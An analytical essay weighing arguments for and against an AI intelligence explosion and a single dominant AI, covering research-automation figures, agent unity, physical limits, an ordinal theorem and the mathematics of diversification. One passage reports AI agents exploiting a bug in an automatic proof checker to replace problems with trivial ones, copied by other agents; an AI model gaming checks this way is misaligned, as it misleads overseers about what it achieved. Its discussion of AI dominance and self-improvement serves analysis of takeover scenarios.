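In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predicting sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is a strong claim, and that its supporters haven't provided the strong evidence it needs. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and a process can't go faster than its slowest essential part allows. Physical resources are limited. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

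Computer chips are a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that AI could meet this growing need for researchers more easily than people can. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work. They acknowledge that this speeds up only the thinking in research, since AI researchers still have to wait for experiments.

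The returns to research in this example were also high. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over four decades, at one doubling every two years. By Eth and Davidson's measure, the return was nearly 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas did become harder to find, but a feedback loop would still have accelerated if each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers.

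The argument from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale, since a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because it depends on the question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. His demand for strong evidence applies most strongly to the claim that growth will keep accelerating indefinitely. A thousandfold gain needs only ten doublings, and in the table above it doesn't need acceleration.

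### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence, with something that might counter each one:

| Obstacle | How it could slow AI | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality human data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Chips, energy and investment can't keep up | Revenue from AI, and more efficient systems |
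| Current methods | Large neural networks can't reach human level | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough | AI that helps to design and run tests |
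| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or a public backlash lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

They regard the importance of each as an open question. The abstraction problem would affect even an AI with unlimited computing power. They doubt that a language model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation.

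Poor evaluation could also stop an intelligence explosion, because a system can improve itself only if it can tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A system that relied on such a checker to guide its self-improvement could become much better at cheating without learning any mathematics.

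Several of the counters to these obstacles rely on AI that is already quite capable, so the obstacles will matter most if they come early. For example, a data shortage that stops AI before it can do useful research would also stop it from helping to solve the shortage.

### The evidence from 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own systems speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

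- Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The company published this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.
- Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

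All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures how fast AI is improving. Engineers can write more code without making more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures its computing use rather than the results. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

Anthropic has since tried to measure automation more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Tadepalli, who describes a catalogue of 378 kinds of task in Anthropic's research, notes that the company published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't use the individual ratings.

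Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, and doubling research effort doubles efficiency. So the feedback sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

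Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has risen fourfold over those 16 points, it has risen about 9 per cent per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold rise. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining.

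The calculation is rough, and it averages over a period in which AI became much more useful. A recent one-point gain may have helped researchers more than an early one did, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other evidence from September also suggests that the large reported gains in productivity haven't yet produced a similar acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat.

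If the feedback does become strong enough, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to just over 50, and speeding up that process further saves almost no time. Progress would then slow until AI could also speed up the other process.

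They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires. AI might improve very rapidly at software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and it can get quick feedback, but much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

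## When many processes count as one agent

If AI takes over AI research, one company could have a million AI researchers running on its own computers. If these are a million agents, each relies on many others, as step 5 of the argument predicts. If they are one agent, the company has a single system that improves itself without anyone's help. The hardware is the same in both cases, so whether an AI must rely on others depends on what counts as a separate agent.

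### Three tests

To find out whether a group of processes acts as one agent, we can ask three questions about it:

- Shared goal: do all the parts want the same outcome, so that each would give up its resources if another part could use them better?
- Shared control: can some procedure decide what every part does, and stop any part that does something else?
- Shared information: does what one part learns reach the others in time for them to use it?

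Processes can have identically worded goals without sharing a goal. A thousand copies of a program that all have the goal of curing malaria share it. But if each copy's goal is to keep its own server running, the copies have a thousand different goals and will compete when electricity is short.

| Case | Shared goal | Shared control | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices in one model's reasoning | Yes | Yes, one network writes every word | Yes, it is all in one text |
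| A thousand copies of one model | Usually, unless the goal refers to the copy itself | Only if something directs them all | The same at first, then only what they exchange |
| A company | Partly, since staff also want pay and promotion | Largely, but staff can resign | Partly |
| An alliance of rivals | Only for a limited purpose | No | Only what each member chooses to tell |
| A planet-sized computer | Depends on its design | Possible, but slow | Yes, after a delay |

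The argument depends on whether a part can withhold its help. A part that shares the goal has no reason to withhold it, and a part under full control can't. A pianist depends on both hands, for example, but doesn't have to bargain with them. So passing either the goal test or the control test is enough to remove the kind of dependence that could stop an AI from dominating.

A lack of shared information damages unity less than conflicting goals do. Two rescue teams without radio contact may search the same valley twice, but neither has any reason to work against the other.

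Only the alliance clearly fails on both goal and control. A company is an intermediate case because its staff can strike or leave, but a company staffed by AI might be much closer to a single agent. Genewein and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind report supplied the earlier list of limits, suggest that a fully automated corporation could have aims distinct from those of the AIs inside it. They also point out that human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

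### Why size forces division

A planet-sized computer could have one goal and one owner and still have trouble acting as a unit. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) examines very large computing systems. Physics limits how small and how fast each component can be, so beyond some point a system can become more powerful only by running more components in parallel. These components have to communicate, and no signal travels faster than light.

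Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, long enough for a processor that steps once a nanosecond to complete about 42 million steps. If a computer the size of the Earth ran at that speed, each side's information about the other would always be at least 42 million steps old.

Sandberg measured this problem with the ratio

$$S = \frac{d}{vt}$$

where $d$ is the size of the system, $v$ is the speed of its signals and $t$ is the time one step takes. $S$ is therefore the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and its cells take about a millisecond per step, so $S$ is about 1. For a microprocessor in 1999 it was between 0.001 and 0.01. For our Earth-sized computer it is 42 million.

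A system can reduce $S$ by being smaller or slower. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post about planet-sized computers, Sandberg calculated that one with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could keep all its parts in step only at about 25 steps a second. At a billion steps a second, only a few centimetres of it could stay in step. He also estimated that a humanlike mind could extend up to 30,000 kilometres at normal speed before delays began to slow it down, but only 30 metres if it ran a million times as fast.

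Heat makes the division worse. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a larger one has to produce less heat per cubic metre. In one of the post's examples, a computer that runs at 3 per cent of its full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so it can be a thousand times as wide and do about 30 million times as much computing in total. But the regions that can stay in step become only about 32 times as wide, so the computer contains some 30,000 times as many of them. An agent that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore have to be more divided.

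A divided system can still be one agent. The human brain has the same problem on a small scale. Its lower levels react quickly and handle most perception and movement, while slower levels step in when needed. Sandberg notes that the conscious mind takes credit for actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier, and still experiences itself as one. He conjectures that a hierarchy with more levels could keep a much larger mind unified.

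Many important decisions also take much longer than light takes to cross a planet. The two sides of an Earth-sized computer could exchange about a million questions and answers in a day, so they could easily agree on what to do tomorrow. Agreement between stars would be much harder, because a message from the Sun to the nearest star takes more than four years, and the two ends might learn very different things in that time.

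### A society inside one model

Evans and colleagues regard division as the source of intelligence. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and an even larger number of AI agents working in shifting combinations, with intelligence "growing like a city".

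This history is good evidence that groups can achieve more than individuals, but it doesn't show that power stays spread among many groups. Rome, for example, was a city that conquered its neighbours. Evans and colleagues themselves describe states and corporations as collectives that act with an agency no member fully controls. One such collective could be the dominant agent that step 6 is supposed to rule out.

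They also claim that single AI models contain societies. The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to six models. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The other four were not trained to do this. Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the results for four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints, and attempts to reconcile them.

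The reasoning models showed far more of these signs, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the models' longer reasoning. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint. Gemini identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's work on one chemistry problem, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions and another voice that recalled similar reactions.

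Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could count voices reliably by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. So it can tell voices apart in a text, but it would presumably also find several voices in a play written by one person.

The researchers then found a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that tends to accompany expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 (a solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$). The model's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they suppressed the pattern instead, it fell to 23.8 per cent.

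They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on puzzles of this kind, rewarding it for correct answers and correct formatting but never for conversation. It still began to write questions to itself and objections to its own reasoning, and partway through training it was writing in two distinct voices that used "we". Showing the model dialogues before this training helped more than showing it monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps, accuracy was about 38 per cent with dialogues and about 28 per cent with monologues. Without either kind of example, the model learned more slowly but eventually caught up.

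The intervention is the most persuasive part of the study because strengthening a pattern in the model changed its accuracy. But it is better evidence about one pattern, surprise, than about conversation in general. Strengthening the surprise pattern added nearly 28 percentage points, whereas strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern of another kind. Surprise needn't involve conversation, since people working alone also say "oh, wait" and check their arithmetic, and the model did check its results much more often. Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but that doesn't show that the rest came from conversation.

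Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. By the three tests, at least, the voices are one agent, because a single network produces all of them, each can draw on everything the others have written, and none can leave or demand anything in return for its help. The study therefore supports the part of step 4 that recommends diverse methods. But it weakens step 5, because a model that can generate both sides of an argument gets some of the benefit of other agents without having to rely on any.

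A model that talks to itself can't learn facts it has no way of working out. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes the same point about copies with the same parameters, which can't give one another outside evidence. The copies may also stop disagreeing. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debate among five copies of one model made their answers almost perfectly correlated. An AI therefore needs some contact with the world, which it could get from cameras and experiments as well as from partners.

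The number of processes is also a poor guide to whether they can check one another. Evans and colleagues want governments to have AIs with values of their own that audit the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. If the department's AI and the company's AI were copies of one model with the same goals, the auditor might miss the same problems the company's AI had missed, and it would have little reason to object to any problems it did find.

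### Whether large agents break apart

A group that is one agent today may later stop being one. In Palladium, Tivy argues that a large agent has to create specialised parts, which turn into factions. His example is a future superintelligence that doesn't know whether to rely on industrial machinery or on self-replicating nanotechnology. It can't settle this by thinking, so it has to build both on a large scale and compare them. The two projects then compete for space and resources, and their plans conflict.

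Tivy compares the parts of a singleton to the armed services, intelligence agencies and large cities of a state. He says that even if the parts agree on ultimate values, their practical interests can't be reconciled, and that with no outside enemy to unite them, each tries to become independent of the rest.

He doesn't think shared values solve the problem, because a successful agent changes the world its values were about. He thinks this has happened to the idea of liberty in America, which was clear in the eighteenth century and has become ambiguous. Two parts of a singleton might begin with the same goal and later disagree about what it means.

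Tivy doubts that AIs could avoid these problems by reading each other's code. A singleton's two data centres, one in the east of the United States and one in the west, could each try to prove that the other would cooperate. But Tivy argues that Gödel's theorem and related results limit what a reasoning system can prove about itself. He says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for a design that avoids these limits, and failed.

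Genewein and colleagues describe AIs that would have much less reason to split. Similar copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to each of them. The report describes a possible future with huge collectives of nearly identical instances that keep sharing knowledge over long distances and cooperate to an extreme degree. It counts such a collective as a single superintelligence, even if it has millions of instances.

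This makes Tivy's comparison with human institutions much weaker. An admiral gains status when he wins a bigger budget for the navy, and nobody can turn him into a general overnight. But a copy in the eastern data centre gains nothing from that data centre's growth unless its goal refers to that particular copy, and a copy from the western one could replace it within minutes. Separate instances can already coordinate to some extent. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a large scale.

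Genewein and colleagues describe the unified collective as one possibility and a market of very different specialists as another. They also don't know how much a group of near-identical copies can gain from working together. Such copies have little to disagree about, but they may add little to one another's abilities unless they specialise, and then they could start to disagree.

Specialists can have different skills but the same goals. A surgeon and an anaesthetist both want the patient to live. The danger for a large AI is that training a copy in new skills may also change the copy's goals. Regularly merging the copies would correct this drift, but it might also undo some of the specialisation. So Tivy is probably right that a large agent would have to keep working to stay unified. He hasn't shown that this work must fail, since parts can rely on one another without mathematical proof,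 as people do. He also doesn't say how long it would take to fail, and an agent could dominate everyone else for fifty years if it stayed unified that long.

### A theorem about lone designers

There is also a mathematical argument that a machine working alone can't keep improving on itself. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) considered imaginary machines that have no contact with the world and forever list truths they know. He measured their intelligence by how far they can count past infinity.

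The numbers used for this are called ordinals. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$ (omega), comes after all the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is followed by $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$ and so on, and much later by $\omega \cdot 2$ and $\omega^2$. A computer program can serve as a name for an ordinal if everything it prints is a name for a smaller one. A program that prints nothing names 0, a program that prints that program names 1, and a program that runs forever, printing names for all the finite numbers, names $\omega$. Naming larger ordinals requires repeatedly spotting patterns and going beyond them, which Alexander considers part of intelligence. A machine's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those it knows how to name.

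Suppose that machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is truthful. A can write a program that runs B and prints every name that B recognises. Because B is truthful, all of these are genuine names, so A knows that its program names an ordinal, and this ordinal is larger than any that B can name. A's level is therefore higher than B's.

A machine that designs its own successor would presumably know the successor's code and want it to be truthful. If it knows the code and knows that the successor is truthful, then the successor must be less intelligent than its designer on Alexander's measure. Part of the result holds even if we reject that measure. If every machine in a chain knows the next machine's code and knows that it is truthful, the chain must end, because a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. For example, a decreasing sequence that starts at $\omega$ must drop to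 a finite number at its first step, and it can then take only finitely many more steps before reaching 0.

Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, but he also found a possible way around the theorem. Two machines could each write half of a successor's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem wouldn't apply, and the successor might be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, according to which no line of organisms can reproduce asexually for ever.

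The partner that a self-improving AI seems to need, according to this argument, could be a copy of itself. The two designers can have the same goal and owner, as long as they don't share all their information. A lone designer might not need a copy if it let a random process choose part of the successor's code and never read that part.

The theorem's assumptions are also far from real engineering. It requires the designer to know that its successor will never assert a mathematical falsehood, but engineers usually have only test results. Seeing the successor get a million answers right doesn't give the designer that knowledge.

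Real machines also learn from the world after somebody builds them. Alexander replies that we could tell the designer everything its successor has observed so far, and the theorem would apply again. But this doesn't show that the designer would have stayed ahead without its successor's evidence.

The least realistic assumption is unlimited time. A has an advantage over B because A can work out everything B will ever say. The programmer of a chess computer has the same advantage, since she knows the code and could in principle calculate every move by hand. She still loses to it, because one move might take her thousands of years. Alexander's measure doesn't account for speed, so a successor that reasoned exactly like its designer but a million times as fast wouldn't rank any higher.

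Without the measure, the theorem shows that the chain of designers ends but doesn't limit the number of generations. The chain could have a million designers, and the fast takeoff in the earlier example needed only twenty doublings.

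## Why limited resources favour diverse methods

An AI with a fixed amount of computing power can use it all on its best method or divide it among several. According to Step 4 of the argument, it should divide it, because diverse methods and other agents cover an AI's weaknesses with the fewest resources. This strategy, called diversification, spreads resources over methods, models or partners that fail in different ways. The mathematical support for using diverse methods is good, but it doesn't automatically extend to using other agents.

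### Averaging estimates

Suppose that $n$ forecasters each estimate tomorrow's temperature and we take the average. Each forecaster is right on average but misses by some amount on any given day. Write $v$ for the variance of a forecaster's errors, which is the average of the squared errors. Write $c$ for the correlation between two forecasters' errors, which is 1 if they always make the same error and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If every forecaster has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average is

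$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

The variance of the sum of the estimates contains $v$ for each forecaster and $cv$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives $(nv + n(n-1)cv)/n^2$. This simplifies to the formula.

With $v$ at 1, the variance of the average is:

| Forecasters | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.6$ | $c = 1$ |
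|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 1 |

However many forecasters we add, the variance of their average never falls below $cv$, where $v is the variance of each forecaster's error and $c$ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 therefore has a higher variance than the average of two whose errors are uncorrelated. Even a million forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 do worse than two with a correlation of 0.1. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If every thermometer reads two degrees too high, their average will also be two degrees too high.

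When forecasters differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones should get more weight. Suppose two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better forecaster alone. Giving the better one 80 per cent of the weight lowers the variance to 0.8, so even a much worse forecaster can help if we know how far to trust it. This depends on the errors being different. If their correlation were 0.5, the best weight for the worse forecaster would be zero.

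The formula leaves out the resources that extra forecasters use, but an AI with limited resources has to give each method less when it adds another. For example, a polling company might be able to afford 10,000 interviews. Its telephone polls have two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from interviewing only some of the voters, and its variance, $e$, doubles if the company does half as many interviews. The other error, with variance $s$, comes from the method itself, since some voters never answer the telephone, and making more calls doesn't reduce this error. A telephone poll that uses the whole budget has a variance of $s + e$.

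Now suppose that the company divides its interviews equally among $n$ methods, such as telephone, post and doorstep interviews, whose own errors are unrelated. Each poll is smaller, so its variance is $s + ne$, and the average of all $n$ has a variance of

$$\frac{s + ne}{n} = \frac{s}{n} + e$$

Dividing the budget among $n$ methods leaves the variance from sampling error, $s$, unchanged and divides the variance from the methods' own errors, $e$, by $n$. If $s$ and $e$ are both 0.5, using ten methods instead of one reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.55 without extra interviews. If the telephone polls had only sampling error, dividing the budget would not reduce the variance.

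Diversification helps most with errors that more spending on one method wouldn't remove. A company that could afford to interview every voter who has a telephone would still benefit from knocking on doors to reach those who don't. Limited resources mainly restrict how many methods it can use, because each one also costs money to set up.

### Sharing a machine among algorithms

Diversification can also save time. In *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) applied ideas about financial risk to algorithms and presented a general way to combine existing ones into programs that they considered clearly preferable to any of the originals. According to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), they tested it on graph colouring, where a program has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have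 the same colour.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that a method solves a problem in either 1 hour or 100 hours, with equal chance, and nobody can tell which in advance. It takes 50.5 hours on average. Now let $n$ methods share the same machine, so that each runs at $1/n$ of its normal speed, and suppose that whether one is fast tells us nothing about the others. If at least one is fast, the machine solves the problem in $n$ hours. The chance that all of them are slow is $1/2^n$, and the machine then needs $100n$ hours. The average is therefore

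$$n + \frac{99n}{2^n}$$

| Methods sharing the machine | Average time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 hours |
| 2 | 51.5 hours |
| 5 | 20.5 hours |
| 9 | 10.7 hours |
| 10 | 11.0 hours |
| 20 | 20.0 hours |

Running ten different methods on the same machine cuts the average time from 50.5 hours to about 11. Ten identical copies of one method would all be fast or all be slow, so sharing the machine would raise the average to 505 hours. Adding methods doesn't always help, since two take slightly longer on average than one, and each method beyond the ninth adds more time than it saves.

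The AI could do better still by running the ten methods in turn for an hour each. It would then need only about 2.1 hours on average to finish. All these gains depend on running times varying unpredictably. If every method always took 50.5 hours, sharing the machine among ten would take 505 hours, and the AI should just pick one.

Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues observe in *A Portfolio Approach to Algorithm Selection* that a kind of problem rarely has one best algorithm, since different algorithms do well on different instances. Versions of a single program can also have different strengths. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, Gomes and Selman (2013) studied programs that fill in Latin squares, which are grids where no symbol appears twice in any row or column. They ran four versions of a search program 10,000 times each on an empty grid with 20 rows. One version was the most likely to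 finish almost at once, but another did better when the search went on for longer.

The best combination of these two versions depended on how many processors were available. With two processors, running the steadier version on both was best. With five, a mixture of two quick and three steady gave a shorter average time at slightly more risk. With twenty, running the quick version on all of them was best, because the program made some of its choices at random and at least one copy would probably finish quickly. On grids with a fifth of the squares already filled in, the steadier version did better throughout, so there was no reason to mix the two.

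### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, provided that they never check the same option twice.

Imagine three closed boxes, each of which may contain a coin, and suppose all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. Whichever box we open first contains a coin in half of the arrangements. We learn nothing about the other two by opening it, so the next box also has an even chance of containing one. On average, no order of opening the boxes finds coins faster than any other.

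Almost all of the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average have no pattern to learn, but the real world has many patterns. Someone who finds mushrooms under one oak tree is sensible to look under the next one, because mushrooms grow in similar places. Wolpert and Macready's result therefore doesn't rule out an AI that is good at everything, or prove that an AI needs other methods or partners. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to environments with simple patterns, and on that measure a single agent, AIXI, scores highest.

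The theorem also applies to teams. A team with a fixed rule for combining its members' suggestions is itself a search method, so it does no better than any of its members on average over all possible problems.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) describes a simulation in which agents searched for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. When it got stuck, the next agent took over from the same point. Groups of ten randomly chosen agents reached higher values on average than groups of the ten agents that performed best alone, because the best agents tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places.

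Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Its main assumptions are:

- All the agents agree on how good each solution is.
- An agent that starts from some solution never ends at a worse one.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some agent in the population can improve on it.
- One kind of agent is better on average than every other kind.

Under these assumptions, a large enough group chosen at random from a much larger population will almost certainly do better than a group of the same size made up of the population's best individuals.

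The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem is trivial because of what the two groups contain. In a very large population, the "best individuals" are all copies of the single best agent, which is assumed to get stuck sometimes. The random group is large enough to include every kind of agent, and it is assumed that one of them can always make the next improvement. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, and that computer scientists already knew about those benefits.

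Her criticism seems right, but two agents with different abilities can still do better than two copies of the stronger one. Suppose Ann can answer questions 1 to 8 in a quiz of ten, and Bob can answer only questions 5 to 10. Ann is the better player, but two copies of Ann would still get 8, while Ann and Bob together get 10. This works only if they can tell whose answer is right when they disagree. Hong and Page assumed that agents can do this by having them all value each solution the same way. Their agents also share solutions while asking for nothing in return, so they could just as well be ten methods inside one AI.

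### Why the sea has many kinds of plankton

Millidge, whose talk makes most of the argument from scarcity, bases his case for diversity on ecology. The ocean holds a great many kinds of plankton, although they compete fiercely and most of the ocean is so alike that we might expect a single best kind to have replaced the rest.

Millidge's explanation begins with the fixed energy budgets that make organisms specialise. Species also create openings for one another, as trees provide shade for ferns. When one species becomes very common, others gain more by evolving to exploit it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and he compares it to a coalition forming against whoever is winning.

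We can write a simple model of the last effect. Suppose that one type of organism has an advantage $a$ over another, and that each type loses $k$ times its share of the population to enemies that specialise in it. If the shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the population settles where

$$a = k(p_1 - p_2)$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 1, the better type ends up with 60 per cent of the population and the other with 40 per cent. But the difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so if $a$ is larger than $k$, the better type replaces the other completely.

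Whether AI would resemble plankton therefore depends on how large the leader's advantage is and how much its rivals can gain by targeting it. Something similar happens with software, where criminals gain most by attacking the most widely used systems. But rivals also need time to adapt. If the leading AI improved a thousandfold in six months, as the AI in the earlier example did over the last ten of its twenty doublings, it would have changed too much for a rival that needed a year to exploit the weaknesses it had first found.

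The energy argument is also weaker for AI than for plankton. It shows that specialised parts do better than parts that attempt everything, but the specialised parts may all belong to a single body. Millidge points out that a bacterium has to do nearly everything for itself, while a liver cell can specialise because the rest of the body does the other work. He thinks minds joined together could specialise far more than separate ones.

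### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with groups on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. Centralised groups had an agent in charge, decentralised groups debated among themselves, and hybrid groups did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and kind of group. To make the comparison fair, they gave a single agent as many steps in total as a whole group.

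| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 81% better | 57% better |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office work | 62.9% | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Typing commands to run a computer | 34.4% | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 39% worse | 70% worse |

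These differences are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the best groups on financial analysis raised it from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Across all tasks, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average. The figures for software and computer commands are less reliable because each combination attempted only 20 problems.

The researchers looked at the agents' records to find out why the results differed so much. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news and regulations, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a lead agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks didn't divide up this way. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and then had fewer steps left to build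 the wall.

Groups also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If so, the benefit of groups may shrink on any given task as AI improves, though people will presumably also give better AI harder tasks.

Anthropic reported a much larger benefit in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided a research question among several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 working alone. But it used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On a separate test of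 web browsing, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the system's advantage may therefore have come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Larger groups of agents also use more tokens. In the software projects studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each extra agent raised both total token use and token use per agent.

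### Comparisons at equal cost

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same limit on thinking tokens. Each question required several facts in sequence, such as who founded a company and then where that person was born. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8 per cent correctly on average, and the best of five kinds of group answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.3 per cent. Groups were ahead with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for any of the systems to do much reasoning.

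Their explanation uses a theorem called the data processing inequality,

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything a single agent can read, $M$ is the messages that agents in a group write from the same material, and $I$ measures how much information one thing contains about another. A summary of a report can't contain more evidence than the report, so a perfect reader would never prefer the summary. Real models are imperfect readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the text with random tokens, a group that worked through it in stages did clearly better than a single agent. With 30 per cent replaced, the single agent was still ahead.

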